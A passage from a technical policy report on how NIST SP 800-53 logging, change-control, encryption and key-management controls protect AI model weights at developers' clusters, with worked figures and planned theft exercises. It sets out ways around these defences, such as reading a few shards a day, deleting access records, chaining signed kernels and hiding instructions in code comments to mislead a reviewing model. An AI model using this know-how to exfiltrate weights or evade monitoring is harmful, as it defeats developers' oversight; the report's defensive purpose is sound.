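This comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or just under 1 terabyte a year. A complete record of who accessed the weights over a year would take about as much storage as the weights themselves, so a developer has little reason to leave logging off.

Host logs are much larger than the storage log. If each of the 3,000 training servers records 100 events per second, such as programs starting and opening files, the cluster produces about 26 terabytes of host logs a day, almost 10,000 times as much. *Monitoring HPC Security at LLNL* (Lee, 2024) reports that the log store at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with some of the world's largest supercomputers, had about 112 terabytes of flash storage and 2 petabytes of disk in September 2023. The example cluster's host logs would fill those disks in about eleven weeks, or several times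 that long if compressed.

### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

NIST has written guidance on this trade-off in SP 800-234, an overlay for high-performance computing (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). It released the final version in May 2026. SP 800-234 lists AI training among the uses of such systems. The overlay builds on the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls.

The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) notes that thousands of machines working in parallel may log the same event many times, and that the volume can slow the system down. It therefore advises organizations to remove duplicates and allows them to log fewer types of event where the risk is tolerable. It warns that cutting the logs of administrators' actions may be riskier than cutting others.

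It also ranks the parts of a system by how detailed their logging is. The machines that administrators use to manage the cluster come first, followed by the machines where users log in, with storage and computing nodes last.

That order makes sense for a research laboratory, where an intruder who takes over the management machines can control everything else. It suits weights poorly, because checkpoints are in storage and live copies are on the computing nodes. But the draft tells organizations to put logging resources where the risks are, so a developer could follow it and still log every access to weight files.

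An organization that follows the overlay also has to add the controls that appear only in the high baseline. The draft's list of controls omits AU-10 and the enhancements that store logs on separate machines and protect them cryptographically.

### What logging costs a training job

Guo and colleagues do not say in the draft how much logging slows a cluster. On 24,000 accelerators, each 1% of lost speed wastes the work of 240 of them.

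How much logging slows training depends on where it happens. The storage system can write its three records per shard without involving the accelerators, and three kilobytes is negligible next to a 500-megabyte shard. Detailed logging on the hosts is riskier because the same processors also feed data to the accelerators. In synchronized training, every accelerator waits for the slowest one at each step, so a logging program that briefly stalls one server delays all 3,000.

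Developers can measure this by running the same training job with host logging on and off. Sharing the results would help others, but Guo (2024) observes in *NIST HPC Security Working Group* that institutions with such systems often work in isolation and consider some information too sensitive to publish.

Network monitoring can avoid the problem by inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original continues at full speed, as the draft overlay suggests. However, such a monitor can raise an alarm but cannot block traffic.

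### Why a theft looks like a normal load

On an ordinary day, the example developer's replicas read 500 terabytes of weights from storage, and the three restarts read another 36 terabytes. A thief who reads the finished model once adds 1 terabyte, less than 0.2% of that total.

An alarm based on volume would miss this. If replicas restart independently and the daily total averages 500 copies, it will normally vary by about 22 in either direction. An alarm set at three times that variation would not go off until a thief had made about 67 extra copies in one day. Even that many would be hard to notice on a day when the developer releases a new version and restarts every replica.

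Matching the storage system's log against the scheduler's works much better. Every full read of the weights should correspond to a replica start or a job restart. If the scheduler logged 503 starts and restarts and the storage system logged 504 full reads, one read is unexplained and someone should investigate it. The high baseline requires the developer to compare logs in this way (AU-6(3)) but does not specify which logs.

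Some alarms will be false, for example because a record went missing. If the matching wrongly flags one load in a thousand, staff get about one false alarm every two days, which they can handle. If they match each of the 322,000 daily shard reads separately with the same error rate, they get more than 300 false alarms a day.

Grouping shards into loads reduces the number of alarms, but a patient thief can then avoid detection. Someone who reads ten extra shards a day has the whole model in fifty days without ever making a full load. To catch this, the developer also has to count the unexplained shards each account reads over several months, which requires keeping the original records.

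According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in its August 2026 logging guide that logs can be useless in an investigation if they arrive late, have unreliable time stamps, or survive only as summaries. If AI tools sort through alerts, as is likely at an AI developer, CISA advises keeping their output linked to the original records and leaving decisions with serious consequences to people.

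Matching the storage, key and scheduler logs cannot detect an intruder who copies the weights from the memory of a working replica, because the copying adds no entry to any of them. The developer then depends on monitoring what leaves the network. SI-4 requires this in general terms, but no baseline includes SI-4(18), which covers searching outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration.

### Logging key releases instead of file reads

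If the developer encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key, a thief who copies the files can't use them without requesting the key from the key service. The developer can then concentrate on monitoring these requests. The example has 527 a day (24 for saving checkpoints, three for restarts and 500 for replicas), compared with 2.7 million storage records.

The key service can also act before a theft happens, by checking each request with the scheduler and refusing any that matches no approved job. A storage log entry only shows that a program has already read the data.

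After a single key release, a program can read and copy the checkpoint any number of times, and the key log will look the same. The program may also be able to save the key for later, which is a problem for key management. A developer therefore needs the key log to find out who could read the weights and the storage log to find out what they read.

AU-10 adds proof of who made a request, usually through a digital signature, but the developer chooses which actions it covers. FedRAMP's list includes adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data but not reading it, so a developer should explicitly add "requesting a key to model weights". A signature also proves only which credential was used to make the request, and an AI agent may be using a researcher's credential.

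### When the thief can reach the logs

A storage administrator can read the weights and may also be able to delete the record of that access. The high baseline therefore requires the developer to limit who manages logging, store records on a separate machine, and protect them with cryptography so that changes can be detected.

AU-9(2), the rule on separate storage, lets the developer decide how often to move audit records. Moving them every evening meets the requirement, but an administrator who copies the weights in the morning then has all day to edit the log. To protect weights, the system should send each record to separate storage as soon as it is written. Cryptographic protection can reveal that someone changed the log, but it cannot restore missing lines.

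The catalog has stronger log protections outside the baseline. AU-9(5) requires two people to approve the deletion of logs, and AU-9(1) requires logs to be stored on write-once hardware. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of safeguards for AI systems, also calls for backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs.

An intruder could also overload or disable logging before taking anything. AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails and lets the developer choose what else to do, which can be as little as overwriting the oldest records. An automatic shutdown, AU-5(4), is not in the baseline, and a developer would hesitate to stop 24,000 accelerators every time a log server fails. The developer could instead have the key service refuse new requests until logging resumes. Training would continue with the weights already in memory, but in the meantime nobody could load another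 copy and the job could not save a checkpoint.

The draft overlay warns that servers without their own disks have nowhere to keep records while the central log is down, so staff have to respond quickly.

### How long detection takes

AU-6 lets the developer decide how often to review its logs. A weekly review is enough to comply, but at 100 megabits per second a thief needs only 22 hours to copy the example model. The State of Wisconsin, which has adopted the same control for its agencies, requires review as close to real time as possible. Developers should do the same for logs of weight reads.

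Detection can be slow, as a case at Google suggests. According to the 2024 US indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google found the uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after the first one, when it searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

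The case shows that evidence of theft can go unnoticed in the logs for months if nobody has a reason to look. It does not show how quickly Google would notice the theft of a terabyte, because the stolen files were documents, which are far smaller than a checkpoint.

AU-11 leaves the log retention period to the developer. Help Net Security reports that federal agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Under that minimum, the records of Ding's 2022 uploads could have been gone by the time Google searched. The White House set these rules in a May 2026 memo and, CyberScoop reports, criticized the previous memo for making agencies keep vast quantities of logs with no clear use. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) predicts that the rules will reach contractors that run systems for agencies, but they don't cover a developer's own research cluster.

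The complaint about volume is fair for host logs, which grow by 26 terabytes a day. But a developer could easily keep weight-access records for five years, since that log grows by only 1 terabyte a year.

### A planted theft

The most direct way to find out whether logs reveal theft is to stage some. The developer could reuse the file of random numbers from the exfiltration test, this time saved as a checkpoint with the same encryption and logging as the real ones. Over three months a small team would steal it 20 times without warning the staff who review the logs. The team would divide the attempts among four methods:

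- loading the whole checkpoint with a valid account
- copying it as a storage administrator and then trying to delete the records
- reading a few shards a day for several weeks
- taking over a replica that has already loaded it

For each attempt, the developer would record whether the staff noticed it and how long they took. A detection counts only if it comes before the full file could have left the cluster over its outgoing links. The developer also has to count false alarms during the same months, since a team that investigates every load would catch every theft but have no time for other work.

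Twenty attempts can expose a bad system, but catching all 20 does not prove that a system is good, because one that catches only 86% of thefts still has about a 5% chance of doing so. The developer should also report the results for each method separately, because an average would hide the most useful result. If the staff catch every unexplained load but miss the thefts from working replicas, more detailed storage logs will not help, and the developer should spend the money on measuring what leaves each replica.

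## Can change control keep up with machine learning software?

A thief who takes over a working replica adds nothing to the storage logs, so the developer also needs to control which programs can run on the machines that hold the weights. SP 800-53 covers this mainly in the configuration management (CM) family, which requires an organization to know what its systems run and to approve changes before anyone makes them. Advance approval suits a payroll system that changes a few times a year, but AI researchers change their code many times a day.

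### What the family requires

FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* lists 56 controls and enhancements in the family. NIST includes 24 of them in the moderate baseline and 32 in the high one. The main controls are:

- **CM-2 (baseline configuration).** The organization keeps an approved record of what a system consists of, and CM-2(3) has it keep earlier versions so that it can undo a change.
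- **CM-3 (change control).** It decides which types of change need approval, approves or rejects each one, and keeps a record.
- **CM-4 (impact analysis).** It works out how a change would affect security before making it. At the high level it does this in a separate test environment and looks for deliberate malice as well as mistakes (CM-4(1)).
- **CM-5 (access restrictions).** It limits who can make changes.
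- **CM-6 (settings).** It uses the strictest settings that still let the system do its work, for example by turning off remote debugging on servers that hold weights.
- **CM-7 (least functionality).** It removes functions that the system does not need. CM-7(5) goes further and blocks every program that is not on an approved list.
- **CM-8 (inventory).** It keeps a list of the system's components.

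Two controls from the system and information integrity (SI) family also apply. SI-2, as reprinted in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, requires an organization to correct flaws and to install security updates within a period it chooses. SI-7(15) requires the organization to authenticate the software it designates before installing it, usually by checking a digital signature. SI-7(15) is only in the high baseline, according to STIGViewer's copy of the catalog, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*.

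As with other control families, a developer can comply without protecting the weights. It could decide that CM-3 applies to operating system updates but not to research code, so no one would have to approve the programs that read checkpoints. It could also fill the blank in SI-7(15) with "the operating system." According to myctrl.tools' *SI-7(15) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, FedRAMP filled it with a stricter value, all software and firmware inside the system's boundary, but FedRAMP's own page now assigns no value.

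### How often the software changes

A training job depends on several layers of software, from the firmware built into each chip to a script that a researcher edited an hour ago. Suppose the developer of the example model has 200 researchers and makes these changes in a year of 250 working days:

| Layer | What it does | Changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and drivers | Let a server use its accelerators | 10 |
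| Compilers and math libraries | Translate the model's arithmetic into instructions for the chip | 6 |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Provides the building blocks for writing and training models | 12 |
| Custom kernels | Perform one operation on the accelerator, such as multiplying matrices, faster than the standard version | 100 |
| Training and serving code | Runs the main training job and answers customers' requests | 5,000 |
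| Experiments | Test researchers' ideas | 250,000 |

The numbers are illustrative. Public versions of PyTorch come out every few months, while each researcher in this example changes an experiment five times a day.

If a reviewer can check ten changes a day, the first five layers need about two full-time reviewers. The experiments need 100 reviewers, or one for every two researchers. The lower layers take more work than the number of changes implies, because a new version of a framework can alter thousands of files and a vendor may supply a driver without its source code.

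Approved lists are also harder to apply to this code than to office software. Researchers write much of it in Python, and a program called an interpreter runs each script. Once the developer approves the interpreter, an intruder can run any script through it. In its discussion of CM-7(5), which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, NIST notes that organizations can control software down to individual scripts and libraries. But the developer would then have to update its list every time a script changed.

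SI-7(15) applies before installation, so it misses the accelerator code that some frameworks generate while a job is running, because nobody installs or signs that code.

### One kernel from request to deployment

Suppose a researcher writes a kernel that makes the example model's training 2% faster. The kernel has to run on the chips that hold the weights, and it can read them. A malicious version could copy pieces of the weights to memory where another program can collect them.

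The developer applies the high baseline to the kernel and has a board that meets weekly to approve changes. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, which reprints NIST's discussion, gives boards that approve changes as an example of how to manage them. The times below are illustrative and count every hour of the day.

| Step | Control | Hours of work | Hours of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
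| Researcher files a request | CM-3 | 1 | 0 |
| Security engineer studies what the kernel can read and write | CM-4 | 3 | 48 |
| Test cluster runs it on random numbers in place of weights | CM-3(2), CM-4(1) | 8 | 24 |
| Board approves it | CM-3 | 1 | 84 |
| Build service compiles and signs it | SI-7(15) | 1 | 0 |
| Training job loads it at the next restart | CM-5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | 160 |

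The build service should compile the source code that the engineer reviewed. If the researcher supplied a compiled file instead, the signature would cover code that nobody had read.

The process takes 174 hours, a little over seven days, and the kernel spends 160 of them in a queue. Waiting for the board accounts for almost half the total.

The delay matters more when a researcher has to test many versions of a kernel than when they submit one finished version. A 2% gain on 24,000 accelerators is equivalent to adding 480 accelerators. In a 90-day training run, the developer loses about 8% of that gain if the change is delayed by a week, which it can probably accept. But few researchers get a kernel right the first time, and sending 20 versions through the process one after another would take 145 days.

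CM-3 lets the developer choose who oversees changes and when they meet, so the high baseline does not require a weekly board. CM-3(1), which NIST includes only in the high baseline, requires automated tools that notify approvers, highlight requests that have waited too long and block changes until approval arrives. If the engineer and the approvers each respond within four hours and the test cluster is free, the process takes 26 hours.

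Twenty versions would still take about three weeks at that pace. The researcher can avoid this delay by developing the kernel on machines that hold no weights. The speed of most kernels depends on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on their values, so random numbers work almost as well as real weights. Only the final version then has to go through change control.

### Patching during a training run

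The risk with security updates is that the developer applies too few of them. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, NIST explained in 2025 that deploying a patch shortens the time attackers have to use a flaw, but that a less-tested patch is more likely to disrupt operations.

A software update may disrupt training in ways that are hard to see. A new math library could round numbers slightly differently, and the job would continue with different results. A team may therefore freeze its software for the length of a run. If a vendor fixes a driver flaw on day 10 of a 90-day run, a frozen cluster remains vulnerable for 80 days, and a developer that set its SI-2 deadline for installing updates at 90 days would still comply.

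A developer could instead set the deadline by how exposed each system is. It might allow two days for the replicas, which process text from strangers, and two weeks for a training cluster that is cut off from the internet. Restarts are not much of an obstacle, because the example job already restarts three times a day. The developer should also measure how long it takes to fix flaws, as described in control enhancement SI-2(3). FedRAMP includes that enhancement in some of its baselines, but NIST leaves it out of the high baseline.

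Old software versions are also a risk. CM-2(3) requires the developer to keep earlier configurations, and an old driver's signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the driver. An intruder could reinstall that driver and exploit the flaw. The high baseline does not include SI-2(6), which requires removing old versions, so the developer has to decide for itself to withdraw approval from software it has replaced.

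### Different rules for enclave code and research code

Because there is so much research code, Thiergart and colleagues strictly control only part of it. The March edition of the SL5 Standard includes one control from the CM family, CM-7(5), and uses it to separate code that runs near covered weights from other code.

The developer has to test and sign all code that enters a Weight Enclave, and the tests have to account for the methods a state attacker would use. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding there. This rules out notebooks, where a researcher writes and runs a few lines at a time and sees each result immediately.

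They also fill the blank in SI-7(15) with all code that runs on the enclave's accelerators, including compiled kernels. The accelerator has to check the signature before running the code, which is stricter than NIST's requirement to check it before installation. This would block code generated during a job, so the developer would have to compile and sign all code in advance.

Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models can run code without full human review, and the models' own experiments run only on confined machines with limited privileges. NIST's CM-7(6) is a similar control for software that users install, but it is not in the high baseline.

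In the example, this would remove most of the 250,000 experiments from the approval queue. Experiments that fine-tune a covered model would have to stay in it, because they need the weights and so have to run in an enclave under the stricter rules.

Even if each kernel is signed, an intruder may be able to combine approved operations into an attack. For example, one signed kernel might copy data between two areas of memory, and another might send the contents of an area to a different chip. Both are ordinary operations, but an intruder who controls the server could run them in an order that moves weights out of protected memory.

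Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. Firmware could refuse any sequence of operations that the developer has not approved, or the developer could combine several operations into one kernel and check it as a whole. Either would make each change more work, because replacing one operation would mean checking the whole sequence again. They list the feasibility of such methods for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability as an open question.

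The draft also lets the developer write the list of approved programs and decide how often to review it. Like the hardware root of trust in IA-3, the ban on interactive coding appears only in the guidance, so an assessor might not check it.

### Researchers who need to see inside the model

The main objection to these rules comes from interpretability research, where researchers study activations, the numbers a model produces internally as it processes text. Each question depends on the previous result, so a researcher who runs 40 short pieces of code in a day would need more than six weeks to do the same work if each piece took 26 hours to approve.

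Debugging has the same problem. If a training run starts to fail at night, an engineer wants to look at the numbers immediately. Waiting 26 hours would leave 24,000 accelerators idle, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint without knowing the cause could repeat the failure.

One reply is that the developer can build and sign a set of tools in advance. Researchers outside the enclave would choose a layer, a piece of text and a type of analysis, and the tool would run inside and return the result. For debugging, signed tools could report averages, extreme values and errors from every chip.

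The analysis would have to stay inside because activations are large. If the example model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 one-byte values per token, the activations total 1 megabyte per token. Sending them out at 250 kilobits per second would take 32 seconds per token.

However, each new tool makes the set harder to secure. Suppose one tool lets a user choose the input to a layer and another returns the output. For the parts of a model that only multiply the input by a matrix of weights, a user could work out that matrix column by column by setting one input value at a time. Researchers would most like to apply any function they write to the activations, but allowing that is nearly the same as letting them run arbitrary code.

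Researchers could also develop their methods on smaller models outside the enclave and submit only finished programs. This works for testing a method, but it doesn't help much with behavior that appears only in the most capable model.

These replies answer the debugging objection better than the interpretability one. The developer may need to make an exception for interpretability work, such as allowing recorded sessions inside the enclave with two people present and the usual limit on outgoing data. Refusing any exception would also reduce safety, because interpretability is one way to find out whether a model is pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

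### When models write most of the code

Change control becomes even harder when AI models write the changes. Suppose models write 80% of the code that the example developer adds to its shared codebase, employees write the rest, and some of the models' code runs near the weights.

CM-3 requires the developer to review and decide on each controlled change, but it does not specify that a person must read the code. NIST's guidance in its discussion of CM-5, as reprinted by STIGViewer, is that organizations should let only "qualified and authorized individuals" into systems to initiate changes. An AI agent is not an individual in the usual sense. The simplest reading is that a named employee initiates whatever their agent submits and is therefore responsible for code they may never have read.

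The amount of code makes careful review difficult. If employees write as much as they used to and their work is now one-fifth of the total, there is five times as much code to review, though the increase is smaller if they write less. An approver who once had 40 changes a day, with 12 minutes for each, would now have 200, with less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough time to see what a change is for, but hardly enough to find a deliberately hidden flaw. The record that CM-3 requires could look the same with either amount of review time.

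A developer could have another model review all 200 changes, and it may catch mistakes that a tired person would miss. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write code designed to mislead a reviewing model, for example by hiding instructions in a comment. A model that reviews its own code might also miss the errors it made when writing it.

Human approval can still be a meaningful check if the developer requires it only for code that runs near the weights. Suppose 1,000 changes a year go into the enclaves, or about four per working day. If two people each spend two hours reviewing every change, review takes 16 hours a day, the work of two full-time employees. The high baseline omits CM-5(4), which requires two people to authorize changes to components the developer names, so the developer would have to add it.

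Reviewers should check what the code can do as well as what it appears to be for. A kernel that multiplies matrices has no reason to open a network connection, whoever wrote it. The developer can enforce such limits in software, but reviewers still have to judge whether a permitted operation has a hidden purpose, which is harder.

A developer can also add CM-14, which covers signed components. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) has added CM-14 and four other CM entries that the high baseline omits to its own standard, so there is a civilian precedent for going beyond the baseline here.

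Human approval of every change to research code is no longer realistic, so the confined machine has to provide the protection. The developer should state this in its security plan rather than record thousands of approvals that nobody had time to consider.

### Measuring the cost and the protection

A developer that follows CM-3 already has much of the data it needs to measure the time change control takes. Its records can show when each request arrived, when someone approved it and when the change went live, so the developer can separate time spent working from time spent waiting, as in the kernel example.

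To measure how strict change control affects research, a lab could randomly assign teams to the strict process or a faster one for three months and compare how many experiments they finish. It should also count how often people go around the rules, because the strict process makes theft easier if it leads researchers to copy checkpoints to uncontrolled servers to avoid the queue.

Measuring protection requires trying to get bad code approved. Over several months, the security team could submit 60 altered kernels among the ordinary requests. Each would contain a harmless stand-in for an attack, such as code that copies a block of random numbers to the wrong place. People would write half the kernels and a model would write the rest. The team would send 20 through the weekly board, 20 through the 26-hour process and 20 through AI reviewers alone, then count how many in each group were signed.

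With 20 kernels on each route, only large differences would be convincing. If the board stopped 18 and the AI reviewers stopped 5, the developer would have good reason to keep people involved. If the results were 18 and 16, the developer would need more attempts to tell whether the board was better.

The team should also try to run an unsigned kernel inside an enclave and to reinstall an old driver with a known flaw. If either attempt works, an intruder can skip the approval process, however careful the reviews are. If both fail, and further tests show that the weekly board stops no more altered kernels than the 26-hour process does, the developer can drop the board and save its researchers about six days per change.

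## Do encryption, key management and media controls protect weights in use?

SP 800-53 covers encryption and key management in the system and communications protection (SC) family and storage devices in the media protection (MP) family. Both families protect stored weights much better than weights in use. Even fully approved code needs readable weights, so a developer that encrypts them in storage and in transit still has to decrypt them for the accelerators. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a model with a trillion parameters.

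### Weights in three states

SC-28 covers information at rest, which NIST defines as information located on a system component and "not in process or in transit." CSF Tools' *SC-28* lists its encryption requirement, SC-28(1), in both the moderate and high baselines. A developer that rated its weights moderate would still have to encrypt them in storage.

NIST lets the developer choose between encrypting whole drives and encrypting files. Encrypting a drive protects the weights if someone pulls it out of a rack. But a server unlocks its drives when it starts, and any account with permission can then read the files. If the developer encrypts each file under a separate key, a storage administrator can copy the weights but not use them.

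SC-8 covers information in transit, and SC-8(1) adds encryption. NIST applies SC-8 to internal as well as external networks, and its examples of transmitting devices include servers, printers and fax machines. NIST does not mention the links between accelerators, which carry pieces of the weights throughout training. A developer could therefore treat a rack of accelerators as one component and leave its internal links unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues address this by applying SC-8(1) to every chip-to-chip link in a Weight Enclave.

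Encryption in transit also stops at each end of the connection. Suppose the storage system sends a shard to a server over an encrypted link. The server's operating system decrypts the shard, holds it in ordinary memory and passes it to an accelerator, so anyone who controls the server can copy it before it reaches the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want the data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. The accelerator must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting, and must encrypt any output before restoring that access.

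No control in the high baseline requires encryption or hardware isolation for weights in use. The closest is SC-39, process isolation, which keeps each running program in its own area of memory. The operating system enforces that separation, so SC-39 does not stop an intruder who controls the operating system. SR-9 requires a tamper protection program, and NIST's discussion of it mentions components in use, but a developer could comply by putting numbered seals on its server cases.

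SA-8(19), which is outside the baseline, calls for continuous protection that explicitly includes processing. However, it is a design principle for the components and data that enforce a security policy, such as access rules, so a developer that added it might not apply it to weights.

| State | High baseline | Gap for weights | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Encryption of the information the developer names (SC-28(1)) | Keys may be in ordinary storage | Hardware-protected key store (SC-28(3)) |
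| In transit | Encryption (SC-8(1)) | Links between chips may not count, and the host can read data on arrival | Encrypted chip links, and encryption that ends inside the accelerator |
| In use | Separate memory for each program (SC-39), tamper protection program (SR-9) | Whoever controls the host can read the memory | Accelerator blocks the host (SC-49), tamper protection for compute cores and memory |

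RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has a similar gap. Its six controls for model weights at deployment include encryption at rest and in transit, and hardware-based encryption at rest. None covers encryption or isolation while the model is running.

### What a validated module guarantees

SC-13 requires a developer to decide what it will use cryptography for and which type it will use for each purpose. Many organizations specify "FIPS-validated" as the type, which refers to FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware or software that performs the encryption and handles the keys.

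Independent laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, but private developers may set their own rule.

FIPS 140-3 has four levels, and each adds to the one below:

| Level | Main protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Correct use of approved algorithms; the module can be software on an ordinary computer |
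| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, such as broken seals; operators log in by role |
| 3 | Hardware that resists opening and erases its keys if someone removes a cover; operators log in individually |
| 4 | Detection of physical penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Encryption Consulting, a security firm, notes that FIPS 140-3 also adds tests at the higher levels for non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker learns about a key without opening the device, for example by measuring its power use.

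Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. They also require two such devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They have not settled whether Level 3 is enough against a state. The NSA certifies stronger encryptors, called Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

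Validation covers a module's interfaces, operator authentication, firmware, physical security, key handling and self-tests. *FIPS 140-2 Expiration*, a vendor's guide, points out that validation applies to a defined module, not to a whole product that "supports encryption." Even a Level 4 module will decrypt weights for any program with the right credentials. An intruder who controls the server running that program gets the weights, even though the module is working as its certificate describes.

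### After the FIPS 140-2 deadline

Many modules in use have certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2. After September 21, 2026, NIST will move those certificates to its Historical list, and federal agencies may keep using the modules only in existing systems.

Many replacements were not ready in time. In July 2026, FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. NIST's *IUT list*, which covers only the modules at laboratories, still had 226 entries on November 28, more than two months after the deadline. They included four versions of the hardware module for Amazon's key management service, one of which joined the list in November 2024. The vendors on the list may have other versions with valid certificates, so buyers may still have a choice.

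FedRAMP lets cloud providers move to a validated FIPS 140-3 module, stay on their old module, or adopt a new one before its validation is complete. Providers that choose either of the last two must track the choice as an open vulnerability.

For weights, the deadline matters less than how the developer handles its keys. The deadline did not change how well any module encrypts data, and a thief is more likely to steal a key or trick the key service than to break the algorithm. But "FIPS-validated" is now ambiguous, so a developer should state which version each module meets and whether its certificate is active.

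### Keys for a one-terabyte checkpoint

SC-12 requires an organization to manage its cryptographic keys under rules for generating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying them. The organization defines these rules itself, as it does the parameters of some other controls, so a developer could comply while keeping the decryption key in a configuration file on the same server as the weights.

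A better arrangement uses two kinds of key, because hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them internally, are built to encrypt small pieces of data, not terabytes. The example model's finished weights consist of 500 shards of 2 gigabytes each. The storage software creates a random 32-byte data key for each shard and encrypts the shard with it. A hardware security module then encrypts the 500 data keys with a single wrapping key for the whole checkpoint. The wrapping key never leaves the module, and the storage system keeps the encrypted data keys, about 20 kilobytes in total, next to the shards.

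When a replica starts, it loads the weights in four steps:

1. The replica requests the checkpoint's keys from the key service.
2. The key service checks its conditions: the scheduler has an approved job, the machine is on the approved list, and the hardware and software have proved what they are.
3. The hardware module decrypts the data keys and encrypts them again so that only this replica's accelerators can read them.
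4. The accelerators receive the encrypted shards from storage and decrypt them internally.

If five hundred replicas each load once a day, the hardware module decrypts 250,000 data keys a day, or about three a second. The developer can also limit which keys each accelerator receives. If a replica runs on five accelerators, each one needs the keys to about 100 shards, so an intruder who breaks into one accelerator gets a fifth of the model.

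A thief could send all 500 data keys, which total 16 kilobytes, out of the protected cluster in half a second under the 250-kilobit-per-second limit that makes copying the weights take a year. If an encrypted copy of the checkpoint is at a backup site with a fast connection, the thief can take the file from there and decrypt it with the stolen keys. The developer therefore has to guard encrypted copies too, and keep the data keys where the software on the host cannot read them.

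Rotation, or replacing keys on a schedule, takes little computation for the wrapping key. The hardware module re-encrypts the same 20 kilobytes under a new wrapping key, and the shards do not change. If a data key leaks, the developer has to re-encrypt that shard. Re-encrypting the whole 1-terabyte file takes about eight minutes at 2 gigabytes per second. Neither step protects a copy that a thief has already taken, because the old keys still decrypt it.

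Destroying the wrapping key makes every encrypted copy of an old checkpoint unreadable, including copies the developer has forgotten. But the high baseline includes SC-12(1), which requires an organization to keep its information available if it loses a key. NIST describes escrow, or keeping a spare copy of the key, as a common practice. For weights, the developer should split the spare key among several people and destroy it along with the original, since a surviving spare would keep the old copies readable.

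The high baseline omits SC-28(3), which requires protected storage for keys, and SC-12(6), which requires physical control of the keys when an outside provider stores the encrypted data. If a developer rents its cluster and doesn't add these controls, the cloud provider could hold both the encrypted weights and the keys.

### Shutting out the host

The key service's conditions are worth little if a machine can lie about what it is running. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator and signs a statement of what the program is. On a server with accelerators, it works roughly as follows:

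- The server's processor creates an isolated environment whose memory the operating system and administrators cannot read.
- The accelerator attests to its firmware, as the SL5 Standard asks under IA-3, with a signing key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
- The isolated environment and the accelerator authenticate each other and set up an encrypted channel that passes through the rest of the server.
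- The key service checks signed reports from both and releases the data keys only if the reports match an approved configuration.

An administrator who controls the server then sees only encrypted shards on their way to the accelerator. This is the main protection for weights in use. It relies on attestation under IA-3 and hardware separation under SC-49, which the high baseline does not include but a developer can add.

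How much encryption slows a system depends on how much data crosses the boundary of the protected area. Suppose encryption doubles the time a replica takes to load the example model, from 100 seconds to 200. At one restart a day, the replica loses about 0.1% of its working time, and the text it exchanges with customers is tiny compared with the model. In training, the chips exchange data constantly. If encrypting those links slowed each step by 5%, the developer would lose the work of about 1,200 of its 24,000 accelerators. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a developer should not rely on a measurement from one serving chip when planning a training cluster.

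Current hardware does not fully protect weights in use. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the host's processor to verify code and isolate memory. An attacker who defeats the processor's isolation could therefore defeat the accelerator's too. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and the host's processor need not be trusted.

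Chipmakers do not design for physical attacks, so a technician at a rented data center could place a small circuit between a processor and its memory to record the traffic, or disturb the power supply at the moment a chip checks a signature. If the technician extracts the chip's signing key, a fake machine can produce reports that look genuine. Locked cages, cameras and escorts therefore matter as much as the cryptography.

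Even perfect isolation would leave the replica's own software exposed. A signed report describes the program that the machine loaded. If a customer later sends text that exploits a flaw in that program, they get inside the isolated environment, where the weights are readable. Confidential computing protects weights from the machine's operator, but the developer still needs change control and limits on outgoing data for intruders who come in through the service. Confidential computing also does not hide everything the chip's behavior reveals, such as the timing of its memory use.

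*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof "secure weight module," specialized hardware built to hold model weights, ranked eighth. These rankings are opinions about what is needed. The experts want someone to design and build such a module, which suggests that hardware security modules for keys are no substitute.

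### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published a protocol for this kind of key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers that give their weights to customers who insist on running the model on their own machines (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

Suppose the developer of the example model gives the encrypted 1-terabyte file to a bank. The developer signs a list of conditions, such as which chips and which version of the serving software the bank may use. When the bank starts a replica, the following happens:

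1. The replica requests a challenge, a random value that works only once, from a key broker. The broker is the service that holds the decryption key.
2. The processor, and the accelerator if the conditions require it, produce signed evidence. It ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary transport key that belongs to this launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures and the chain of certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
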